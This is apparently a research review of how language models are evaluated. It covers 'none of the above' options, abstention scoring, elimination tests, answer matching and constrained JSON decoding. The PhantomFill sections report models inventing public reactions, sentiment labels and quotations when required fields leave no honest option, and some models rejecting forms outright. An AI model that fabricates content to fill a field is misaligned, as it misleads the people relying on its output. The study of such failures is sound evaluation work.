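The evidence better supports habit. When both options for a sum were wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected them 0.1% of the time without a warning and 99% of the time with one, so it could tell that both were wrong and had answered anyway. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku even answered sums with random nouns, such as "chair" or "apple", when those were the only options. The habit makes some sense for a test taker, because only 2.5% of MMLU questions include "none of the above".

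Training can make a model more likely to choose "none of the above". Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included the option. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% where "none of the above" was right and fell from 64% to 55% where it was wrong. The untrained model had avoided the option, which raised its score on the second kind of question by leaving it three choices instead of four. Average accuracy across the two kinds still rose by ten points, so the model learned more than to choose the option more often.

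The remaining explanation is that models often compare options without ruling any out. Wang and colleagues took questions that a model had reliably answered correctly and turned each option into a true-or-false question. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right answers but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 95% and rejected 73%. A tendency to answer "true" could produce the same pattern, and Llama's figures seem to partly reflect one.

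Differences between subjects also suggest that models often haven't ruled out the wrong options. Tam and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by 15 to 18% in mathematics and by 48 to 66% in business ethics, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem and see that it is not listed, but in business ethics it may recognize the right answer only when it reads it, and so not notice when the tester has deleted it.

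So habit is the best explanation for simple sums, where the models clearly knew that both options were wrong. On harder questions, many models probably recognised the best option on the list but had no firm grounds to reject the others. The two causes need different remedies, because a warning or a better prompt can break a habit but cannot give a model the grounds it lacks for rejecting an option.

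### Whether models use an exit

Those models are now old. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested newer ones, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. They pooled all 20 options from five questions about the same passage into one list and asked the model to match an option to each question. They then deleted two of the five right answers. The instructions allowed "none" as a reply, but the list did not include it. For comparison, they asked the same questions separately with "none of these" printed as an option. The table shows percentages for four of the eleven models.

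| Model | Answered an unanswerable question: "none" only in instructions | Same: "none" printed | Declined an answerable question: "none" only in instructions | Same: "none" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70 | 24 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92 | 55 | 2 | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99 | 52 | 0 | 11 |

All eleven models answered fewer unanswerable questions when the exit was printed, but all except Gemini 3.8 Flash also declined more questions that they could have answered. Pooling may explain part of the difference, because the long list contains plausible answers to neighbouring questions. The models also had little or no chance to reason before answering. Even so, a developer who mentions an exit only in the instructions should not assume that a model will use it.

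Models can also choose an option such as "none of the above" on questions it was not meant for. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a character in a story has enough evidence to change their mind. In one story, Noor believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk. Tasting almond in the foam is enough to change that belief, but seeing a carton of almond milk nearby is not. An appendix reports 1,440 responses from four models, each answering 90 such items under four conditions that vary the answer options.

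Adding an "insufficient information" option lowered the share of answers saying that the belief should change from 41.7% to 35.0% on misleading clues, but also from 76.7% to 59.2% on clues that did justify a change. If the 90 items were split evenly among good, misleading and irrelevant clues, the option removed 8 wrong answers out of 120 on the misleading clues and 21 right answers out of 120 on the good ones. Some of those 21 may reflect real doubt, since how much evidence is "enough" is a judgement. Even so, a tester cannot assume that the other answers will mean the same thing once an escape option is added.

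Deleting an unpopular option can have a similar effect. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about the importance of family. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%, a ratio of 12 to 1. Without it, the figures might be 75% and 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. If the probabilities came from a fixed belief state, deleting an option would raise the others in proportion and leave the ratio at 12 to 1. Option probabilities are therefore uncertain evidence of a belief state, even when the tester keeps every option.

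Free-text questions offer the easiest exit, because a model can just say that it does not know. The company Artificial Analysis uses them in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the prompt tells the model to answer only if confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* as the numbers of replies in those four grades, the main score is

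100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, which amounts to a 50% confidence target.

The company's "hallucination rate" is a different figure:

*i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it answered wrongly or declined, which is not the same as how often its answers are false. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2 has a hallucination rate of 80%. A model that gets 20 right, gets 16 wrong and declines 64 has a rate of 20%, despite giving twice as many false answers. A model that declined every question would score 0%.

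In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported the lowest rates for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%). Carbon also had the highest main score, so its low rate did not come from declining everything. Other leading models decline much less often. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. In an earlier snapshot of *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

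Current models can therefore recognise many of the questions they cannot answer, at least when the prompt encourages them to abstain. But these tests cannot show whether a model that declined had narrowed the answer down. The "partially correct" label doesn't capture this either, because it covers answers that are right but too vague, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8.

### What the options give away

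Removing all the answer options shows how much a model relied on them. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks, showing the options before the model reasoned, only afterwards, or never. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options first than when they never saw them.

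Adding options will raise a model's score somewhat because the model can guess. If it answers a share *F* of questions correctly without options and guesses blindly on the rest, its score with *k* options should be *F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*. Raman and colleagues call any accuracy above this "exploitation". For example, a model that scores 60% without options should score 70% with four. If it scores 90% with four, the extra 20 points came from information in the options.

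Working out an approximate answer and picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem before answering, succeeded with options and failed without them. The options alone contain some information, since Qwen3-32B beat chance by 13 points without seeing the questions. Multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text performance when models saw the options only after reasoning and had to choose immediately.

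"Exploitation" is a harsh word for some of this. A model that substitutes each option into an equation, or rejects three drugs for good medical reasons, is using partial knowledge. Number-right scoring gives credit for that knowledge but records only the final letter. Eltahir and colleagues use a more neutral term, "elimination credit", for the accuracy a model loses when they pool the options. On passages from QuALITY, a reading test, the loss was 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 24 for Qwen2.5-7B. Pooling with unrelated right answers caused no loss, so the length of the list was not the cause. The weaker models had apparently depended more on finding the least implausible of four options.

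Adding "none of the above" reduced the advantage. Most of the reasoning models that Raman and colleagues tested lost 2 to 15 points when it replaced the right answer in some questions. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose "none of the above" on 58% of the questions where the right answer was missing, and 85% of its "none of the above" answers were correct. But when the researchers hid the questions, reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was right in only 25% of cases. In their written reasoning, the models often treated the task as a trick question. Choosing "none of the above" can therefore reflect a guess about the tester as well as a belief about the answer.

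Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. The 2026 conference version, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, found that the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents its actual mistake.

### The case for forced choice

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that a harder format can hide knowledge that forced choice reveals. They draw on research with children. Infants of six to nine months look towards a named object long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

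In one of Hu and Frank's problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Hu and Frank either had the model write an answer or compared the probabilities it gave to $1.50 and $3. A model might give $1.50 a probability of 4% and $3 a probability of 3%, with the rest spread over other replies. It would seldom write $1.50, but the comparison would show that it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Hu and Frank found that models did better on the comparison than when writing answers, and that the gap was widest for small models and those with less training.

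This seems to conflict with Raman and colleagues' finding that large models gained most from options, but the two studies used options differently. When Hu and Frank compared writing with forced choice, they kept the options out of the prompt, so their models could not reason backwards from them. Raman and colleagues' models could read the options and reason from them. Hu and Frank's argument is therefore a good defence of comparing answer probabilities, especially for weak models, but a weaker defence of asking a strong model to pick a letter. Even then, comparing probabilities shows only which of two answers the model prefers, not that it has ruled out $3.

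### Answer matching

The main proposed replacement for multiple choice is answer matching, which Chandak and colleagues set out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). The model answers in its own words without seeing any options, and a second model checks the reply against a reference answer. AA-Omniscience uses a similar method.

Removing the options also removes the clues they contain and the 25% that a blind guesser would score on four-option questions. It lets a model answer "I don't know" or "not A". But the score then depends on the grading model, and Raman and colleagues warn that such graders may introduce their own biases. Some questions also make no sense without a list of options, such as those that ask "which of the following". After removing such questions and incomplete sentences, Raman and colleagues kept only 7,130 of the 12,032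 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Answer matching does not normally credit partial belief. If only a reply that matches the reference earns a point, the best replies are the same as under number-right scoring, and "not A" earns nothing. A penalty for wrong answers can encourage abstention, but it gives no credit for ruling out A. Free text allows "A or B", so only the scoring rule would need to change. A grader could accept any reply that includes the reference answer and deduct something for each extra candidate. Without the deduction, the best strategy would be to list every drug.

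## Tests that ask which answers are wrong

Elimination tests, by contrast, give marks for ruling options out. Schools and universities experimented with them for decades before researchers tried them on language models.

### Elimination in human exams

In the best-known comparison, *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997), Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo applied seven testing methods to multiple-choice tests in four subject areas. Test-takers made surprisingly heavy use of the methods' special features, and the more able ones judged their own knowledge better, so they could benefit more. No method was best in every subject.

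The main expected benefit of these methods was reliability, meaning that a person would get a similar score on a similar test. Forced guesses add luck to a score, and reporting doubt honestly avoids that. Otoyo and Bush, in *Addressing the shortcomings of traditional multiple-choice tests*, cite reviews of studies from 1953 to 1989, most of which found better reliability. Those studies used subset selection, in which people mark every option that could be right instead of eliminating the wrong ones. In their own trial, 75 computing students took three tests and answered each question both ways. Subset selection looked more reliable in all three, but the sample was too small to be sure.

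*A comparison of multiple-choice test response modes and scoring methods* (1982) tested seven methods in a university art course and concluded that the differences in reliability and validity did not justify the effort of running the tests and marking them by hand. Computers have since taken over the marking, but the students also had substantial difficulty learning to give several marks per question and needed more than a casual explanation. Practice seems to help. In *Use of the Coombs Elimination Procedure in Classroom Tests* (1986), Bradbard and Green found that elimination reduced guessing among 29 statistics students, and that the effect grew over five tests.

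The strongest evidence on guessing comes from real exams. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) compared elimination with negative marking among 683 medical students in Leuven, Belgium. One year group took paediatrics with elimination and gynaecology with negative marking, and the other did the reverse. With elimination, over 95% of students at every sitting left two or more options open at least once, and on average they did so on 15 to 19% of questions. The share of blank answers was about 5 percentage points lower than with negative marking, and the share of single answers was about 11 points lower. Some of those missing single answers would presumably have been guesses, but an answer sheet cannot show which.

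### Marking doubt without raising grades

Traditional elimination scoring raises average marks, which is awkward for a university with a fixed pass mark. In *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* (2013), Bond, Bodger and colleagues had 176 life-science students answer the same questions by elimination and by choosing a single answer, with penalties for mistakes in both formats. Average scores were 48% with elimination and 44% with single answers in the first year, and 38% and 35% in the second. The students knew the same amount in both formats, but elimination gave them more credit for partial knowledge. On a five-option question, someone who correctly narrows the list to two earns 0.75 points with elimination, but an average of 0.375 by guessing between the two in the single-answer format.

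Vanderoost and colleagues used a different rule to keep grades level. If a student leaves *m* of *n* options open and the right one is among them, the score is

(*n* − *m*)/[*m*(*n* − 1)].

If the student strikes out the right answer, the score is −1/(*n* − 1). Average grades did not differ significantly from those under negative marking once the analysis controlled for ability and other differences between the students.

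The rule has a cost, which shows up in the expected score. If *q* is the average probability of the options left open, the expected score is

(*nq* − 1)/(*n* − 1).

Dropping the least likely remaining option raises *q* unless all the remaining options are equally likely. A student therefore maximises their expected score by naming the option they think most likely and striking out the rest. In the rash example, the two-way respondent expects 0.307 points for leaving A and B open and 0.32 for naming A alone. Otoyo and Bush's rule, which awards 1/*m* if the right option is among the *m* selected, favours the same strategy because its expected score is *q*.

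Students reported doubt under both rules anyway, probably because many prefer a safe partial mark to a gamble. Otoyo and Bush's students scored slightly lower as a result. Of 200 test papers, 101 scored higher with single answers and 52 scored higher with subset selection. A language model that followed the stated scoring would have no reason to report its doubt, so a rule may fail for models even if it works for cautious students.

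### Why the method stayed rare

The evidence on whether students like elimination is mixed. Students in Bond and colleagues' study generally preferred it and said they felt more relaxed. In Vanderoost and colleagues' study, students reported less stress with elimination than with negative marking when they rated each format separately, but not when they compared the two directly. They slightly preferred elimination, but the preference was not statistically significant, and only about a quarter of the students answered the questionnaire.

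In *Negatively Marked Elimination-Format Multiple-Choice Questions Are Associated with High Cognitive Load*, Newton, Furby and colleagues (2025) compared elimination with single answers in an online experiment. The 64 science students rated the mental effort of elimination at 7.3 out of 9, against 4.8 for single answers, and 78% preferred single answers. The comparison favoured single answers because only elimination carried a penalty. But when Newton and colleagues removed the penalty for a new group, elimination still took more effort and 72% still preferred single answers. Opinion was more divided among 90 students who had taken real exams with elimination, of whom 53% preferred single answers and 32% preferred elimination.

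Penalties therefore explain only part of the dislike. Elimination also takes more work, since a student who is unsure has to judge every option. The students in Vanderoost and colleagues' study strongly agreed that it took longer. Some students and teachers also objected to giving a future doctor partial marks for an answer that left a "dangerously wrong" option open. The usual scoring rules treat all wrong options alike, although failing to rule out a fatal drug is worse than failing to rule out a harmless one.

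A school that wants more reliable scores can add questions instead of using alternative scoring. *Check The Scoreboard* argues that alternative scoring suits language models better than students, because test anxiety has limited its use in schools and models do not experience test anxiety. Models may still misunderstand the instructions.

### Early attempts with models

The first work on elimination by language models was meant to raise accuracy. Ma and Du (*POE*, 2023) scored every option, discarded those below the average score, and had the model choose among the rest. If the scores are probabilities, the average for four options is 25%. This is the same cut-off as in elimination with a penalty, so both methods would remove the same drugs in the rash example.

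But the method discards at least one option whenever the scores are unequal. If a model gave the four drugs 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the method would discard the last one, although those scores give almost no reason to rule it out. This may do little harm if the aim is to find the best answer, but the discarded options are poor evidence of which answers the model believes are wrong.

A test can also ask the model directly which options are wrong. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger did this in their 2024 paper *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* and reported that language models struggled with process-of-elimination reasoning. *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) took this to mean that asking models to pick out wrong options did not suit the models of the time. It added that eliminating options by their scores often worked less well than asking for the answer.

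Wang and colleagues found that models may pick the least incorrect option. This suggests that a model could rank A first every time and still have no stable view on whether B, C and D are wrong.

### Elimination scores for 31 models

*Check The Scoreboard* is the fullest test of elimination on language models so far. It gave 31 models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU, and SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects). Three models ran too slowly on SuperGPQA, so the SuperGPQA analysis covers 28. In the elimination test, the prompt explained the scoring and asked the model to list the options it thought were wrong. The model could list any number, including none.

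To see whether elimination measures something new, the study compared each model's rank under elimination with its rank by ordinary accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. As a baseline, the study also compared the ordinary ranks with those from a reworded version of the ordinary prompt. On ARC, the correlation was 0.93 for the reworded prompt and 0.80 for elimination, with or without a penalty. On MMLU and SuperGPQA, correlations calculated from the published ranks are about 0.99 for rewording and 0.93 for elimination. Elimination changes the rankings more than rewording does, but only moderately on the two harder benchmarks.

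The larger shift on ARC depends heavily on three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from joint first to 18th, Claude Sonnet 4 from joint first to 13th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 12th to 25th. Together they account for about 60% of the squared rank changes used to calculate the correlation. ARC is also so easy that the models ranked first and 17th by accuracy were only 18 right answers apart, so small differences in score can move a model many places.

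The scores are more informative than the ranks. A model can always strike out every answer except its top answer. Under plain elimination scoring, this earns one point when the top answer is right and nothing when it is wrong, so the expected score equals the model's ordinary accuracy. A model that uses partial knowledge well should score at least that high. Yet 29 of the 31 models scored below their accuracy on ARC, and 30 did on MMLU. The table shows seven models' MMLU scores as percentages of the maximum.

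| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Elimination | Elimination with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 93.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 87.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 84.4 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 90.3 | 87.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 86.1 | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.4 | 14.2 | 31.9 |
| Command R7B | 62.7 | 41.2 | 8.0 |

Command R7B picked the right answer 63% of the time but scored only 8% under the penalty, where striking out nothing would have scored zero. It must have struck out very little or often struck out the right answer.

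Elimination helped more on SuperGPQA, where 18 of the 28 models had elimination scores above their own accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 43% to 58%. On hard questions, a model often cannot find the right answer but can still reject some wrong ones.

### Which models hesitate

*Check The Scoreboard* reports that Llama 3.1 models were reluctant to eliminate options. Its appendix ranks Llama 3.1 70B last of 31 models on ARC and MMLU, the 8B model 29th on both, and the 405B model 24th or 25th. However, these positions match the models' ranks by elimination score, and a low score can have causes other than reluctance.

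Llama 3.1 70B's results look more like a formatting problem. The prompts required replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and a reply that breaks the format may score zero. The model's elimination score was 14.2% on both ARC and MMLU, although its accuracy was 13 points higher on ARC. If doubt were the cause, the model should have eliminated fewer options on MMLU, the harder test. When the prompt asked for a probability for every option, the same model scored zero on ARC, where its ordinary accuracy was 89%. The results for the other two Llama models are better evidence of reluctance, because their scores did not collapse this way.

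Across all the models, elimination rates fell as the questions got harder, as one would expect if the lists partly reflect how much the models know.

### Answers that contradict each other

The study also checked whether a model's replies were consistent with each other. If a model chooses B under ordinary scoring, it must not strike out B under elimination scoring. When it reports probabilities, no other answer may have a higher one than B. Within a model family, larger models and those that reason before answering were generally more consistent.

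For a respondent with a clear favourite, striking out that favourite is always a mistake. A respondent without one can fail the test while their beliefs stay the same, because the check on elimination, unlike the check on probabilities, doesn't allow for ties. The exclusion-only respondent arbitrarily picks one of B, C and D under ordinary scoring, then strikes out A and an arbitrary one of the other three under plain elimination scoring. A third of the time, they strike out the option they picked. Someone who knows nothing picks one option at random and strikes out two at random, so they contradict themselves half the time.

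If a model answers B and then marks B as wrong, it may have been guessing both times, its confidence may have shifted with the wording, or it may have misread the task and listed the options it thought were right. In each case, recording either "B" or "not B" as the model's belief would be a mistake. A tester could narrow down the cause by asking each question several times in the same words, but the published results come from a single run.

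Passing the test proves little by itself, because a model cannot contradict its earlier answer if it never eliminates any options or if it automatically eliminates every option except the one it chose. In the second case, the elimination list adds nothing to the original choice.

### Telling the model which answers are wrong

In another of the study's tests, "answer until correct", the tester, not the model, identifies the wrong answers. After each one, the tester tells the model it was wrong and asks it to choose again, much as the doctor did by ruling out drug A. The score runs from 1 for choosing the right answer first to 0 for choosing it last, so trying the options in random order would score 0.5 on average. On SuperGPQA, GPT-4.1 got 39% right at the first attempt but scored 0.81. It had a lot of partial knowledge that its first answers didn't show, although each new attempt also gave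 it another chance to work on the question.

This method would often separate the two-way respondent, who would choose B next, from the leaning respondent, who would choose B only a third of the time. It reveals the order of a respondent's preferences but not their strength. It also requires models to read much more text. On SuperGPQA, the median amount was 29 times what ordinary questions required. Some models also made poor use of the feedback. On ARC, GPT-5 Nano changed its answer less often than any other model, even though the prompt stated which options were wrong.

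### Partial knowledge or following instructions

The changed rankings could reflect how well models follow unusual instructions as much as what they know. Even rewording the ordinary prompt had large effects on some models' ARC accuracy, raising Llama 3.1 405B's from 86% to 91% and lowering Llama 3.1 70B's from 89% to 77%. GLM-4.6 answered 97% of the same questions correctly but scored 48% when it had to report probabilities, which again suggests that it had trouble with the task or the format.

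The two versions of Qwen3-235B had almost identical accuracy on ARC, at 96.4% for the Instruct version and 96.7% for the Thinking version, which reasons before it answers. But the Instruct version's elimination score was 89%, compared with 96% for the Thinking version. Reasoning may have helped the Thinking version check each option, or it may have helped it understand the task. The requested format also put the list of eliminated options before the explanation, so a model that did not reason first had to choose which options to eliminate before explaining anything.

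The prompt for elimination with a penalty stated a slightly harsher rule than the grading rule described in the study. The prompt offered one point for each wrong option struck out and took away *n* points for striking out the right one, whereas the grading rule is equivalent to taking away *n* − 1. With four options, a model that followed the prompt would strike out options it thought less than 20% likely to be right, while the grading rule rewards striking out any option below 25%. This probably affected few answers, but it matters when inferring a model's confidence from the options it struck out.

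Rewording the ordinary prompt is also a weak baseline, since the model still has to return only one letter. A closer comparison would be to have the model choose its answer and then list all the others. This task requires the same kind of list as elimination but no partial knowledge, so a model that did badly on it would be having trouble following the instructions.

A stronger experiment would control the information the models have, as Poizner and colleagues did by giving students fact sheets that ruled out a set number of options. A tester could give a model a patient's chart that rules out drug A and contains no evidence about B, C or D. If the model struck out A alone, and struck out C and D when the chart ruled those out instead, the answers it struck out would be good evidence of which drugs it had excluded.

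## Required fields and tool calls

The elimination prompts in *Check The Scoreboard* required replies in JSON, and some models probably lost marks for breaking the format. Companies that feed replies into other software have the same problem, because one stray comma can make a reply unreadable. Many developers therefore use *constrained decoding*, which gives zero probability to any token that would break the schema.

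### How constrained decoding works

The software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. Four steps then repeat for every token:

1. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, as usual.
2. The software works out which tokens the grammar allows after the text so far.
3. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, which is called masking.
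4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again, and picks a token from them.

Suppose a model reads a social-media post with no visible replies and has to fill in a field for the public's reaction. If each value is a single token, the probabilities might be:

| Value | Escape value in the schema | No escape value |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 0.94 | 0 |
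| Positive | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Negative | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Mixed | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Without the escape value, the three labels have a total probability of 0.06, so rescaling them to sum to 1 raises "mixed" from 0.03 to 0.50. The program then receives "mixed" half the time, or every time if the software always picks the most probable token. As with rescaled answer letters in multiple-choice tests, the final probabilities do not show that the model put 94% on a value missing from the list.

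Values longer than one token can be even further from the model's beliefs. Suppose a list contains only "happy" and "unhappy", and the model writes the second as "un" followed by "happy". It gives "happy" a probability of 0.02 and "un" a probability of 0.04, but nine times out of ten it would continue "un" as "unclear". The probability of "unhappy" is therefore at most 0.004, a fifth of that of "happy". Because the mask is applied one token at a time, it allows both "happy" and "un", and the model picks "un" two thirds of the time. It must then continue with "happy". *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) credits Park and colleagues with identifying this distortion in 2024.

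Masking can also improve answers. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking never lowers the chance of a right answer, as long as the prompt, the model's reasoning and the expected format stay the same and the schema allows the right answer. If the model would write the right answer with probability *P*, masking changes this to *P*/*Z*, which is at least *P* because *Z*, the product of the sums from step 4, is never more than one.

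Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the proof depends on the schema containing the right answer. In the example, removing the escape value raises the chance of a right answer from 0.03 to 0.50 if "mixed" is right, but lowers it from 0.94 to zero if "insufficient evidence" is right.

### PhantomFill

Usman built PhantomFill around the second case, using posts with no visible replies and support tickets with no transcript. Each model answered the same question about the same input in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was a JSON schema that allowed "insufficient evidence" as an option in closed lists and null in every other field. The third was a JSON schema that required a sentiment label, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation.

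The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model made up a reaction to the posts, sorted from lowest to highest by the rate in prose. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except the two JSON figures for Opus 4.8, which come from 53.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
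| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 used the escape values every time they were available, so it could apparently detect that it had no evidence. For this model, adding one escape value to each closed list would have solved the problem.

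On the 20 tickets without a transcript, GPT-5.5 made up a sentiment label 20 times and a list of complaints three times, but never made up a customer quotation. The sentiment label alone therefore accounts for the 100% figure for tickets, and GPT-5.5 mostly stayed honest in the fields that allowed an honest answer.

"Fabrication" is also a strong word for some of these labels. GPT-5.5 called a customer "frustrated" after reading that the ticket was high priority and that the customer had already been in touch three times. That is a reasonable guess, which many support workers would also make. But the field records it the same way as something the customer said on the phone.

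Models that refused to guess caused a different problem. Haiku 4.5 answered all 40 required forms by explaining in prose why it could not fill them in, and Opus 4.8 broke the schema in 39 of 53 trials. A program expecting JSON would treat those replies as errors. Usman calls this the "refusal tax". On the tickets, Opus instead returned valid JSON in its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. That still breaks a program that expects the original fields, but a developer can easily write code to recognise it.

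None of the three Claude models made up anything about the tickets in any format, even though Sonnet had invented reactions to 90% of the posts. The Claude models and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly when the ticket included the transcript, so they weren't refusing everything. A model's behavior on one kind of form is therefore a poor guide to its behavior on another.

### Limits of the PhantomFill results

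Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The evidence is strong for GPT-5.5 and much weaker for most of the other models. The nine open-weight models already made up a reaction in 91% of prose trials on average, so the required fields could not raise the rate much. Among them, Gemma 4 e4B shows the clearest increase, from 65% in prose to 100% in JSON. Sonnet made up reactions slightly less often in JSON than in prose, and Haiku went from 55% to zero because it rejected the form.

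Haiku's result of zero depends on its freedom to reject the form. Usman ran the four commercial models through command-line coding tools and requested the schema in the prompt, without masking any tokens. Constrained decoding would have prevented Haiku from replying in prose, and nobody knows what it would have put in the fields. GPT-5.5 was also free to refuse but never did, so masking could hardly have made its result worse. The coding tools may also have added hidden instructions. Usman expects that these made the effect look smaller, but instructions written for a coding tool could also encourage a model to follow formats strictly.

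Usman tested constrained decoding on five open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The models made up a reaction in 98 to 100% of trials without escape values and in 100% with them. None used an escape value for sentiment, themes or the quotation. Two used one for the level of controversy, 12 times in total, usually after making up a reaction. Usman takes this to mean that the models avoid the escape value where using it would mean not giving an answer.

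A simpler explanation is that these five models probably treated the post as enough evidence of what people thought, since they had made up reactions in 82 to 100% of prose trials. Controversy may have been harder for them to judge from a like count. The experiment shows that offering an escape value does not make a weak model cautious. But none of the five would have abstained without masking, so the experiment cannot show how masking affects a model that would, like the one in the worked example.

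Another test added an instruction not to infer sentiment. In prose, the instruction cut invented reactions from 39% to 4%, although these figures come from an earlier version of the task. With required fields, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Phi-4 went from 100% to zero by writing null in every field, which the schema did not offer. With only ten trials per model, a model that fails all ten could still have a true failure rate of about 72%, so the instruction may have helped more than it seems. It didn't solve the problem, though, and developers who rely on such an instruction in prose should test it again when they switch to JSON.

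### When the field has an answer

Other researchers have studied constrained decoding on tasks with a right answer that fits the schema. Nguyen and colleagues used arithmetic and letter puzzles. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, had models extract facts from articles, documents and meeting transcripts. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, used PDFs such as credit agreements and company filings. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested models with at most 3 billion parameters. All four compared a schema that appeared only in the prompt with one that the software enforced. The table gives accuracy in percent.

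| Study | Models and task | Schema in prompt only | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, letter puzzles | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| Singh and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, meetings | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| Singh and colleagues | GPT-5.4, meetings | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Six commercial models, PDFs | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Ray | Three small models, puzzles | 19.7 | 11.0 |
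| Ray | Qwen2.5-1.5B, calendar entries | 91.5 | 48.0 |

The first three rows show little change, as do Nguyen and colleagues' other results with matched prompts. Their largest gains, of up to 17.4%, came from schemas that also ruled out impossible answers. In the letter puzzles, the model had to join the last letters of four names, so the developer's schema allowed only four-letter answers. This excluded answers of the wrong length, which the model had failed to rule out without the schema.

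Ferguson and colleagues' scores are low because one type of document, a financial filing with 369 fields, made up 84% of all the fields, and no model produced a valid reply for it with or without enforcement. Enforcement is supposed to guarantee valid replies, but it reduced them from 107 to 77 out of 210. That drop includes 26 replies lost because the providers' systems rejected the schema for résumés. Enforcement raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on research papers from 6% to 51% but lowered GPT-5's accuracy on credit agreements from 87% to 70%.

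Ray's results look worse, but many of the right answers to the puzzles without enforcement were in JSON that a program could not use. Counting only usable right answers, accuracy fell from 12% to 11% with enforcement. The kind of error changed more. The share of replies that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, so a program that checks only the format would have let many more mistakes through.

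The calendar result is harder to dismiss, because all the replies were valid in both conditions. When asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model booked 180 minutes with enforcement. Of the 104 failures with enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. This seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues' proof, since masking should not change a model's replies if they are already valid. The two runs must have differed in some other way. The enforcing software may, for example, have required an order of fields or spacing that the model would not otherwise have used. Ray found that the choice of software mattered for another model, SmolLM2, whose accuracy on the puzzles also rose with enforcement. So a 43-point drop in one small model is a good reason to test a system before using it, but not evidence that constrained decoding generally harms reasoning.

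Letting a model solve the problem before it fills in the form seems to help. In a smaller test of four models, Ray measured 27% accuracy when the schema contained only the answer, 37% when the schema also had room for a short rationale, and 41% when the model answered freely and put the result into JSON afterwards.

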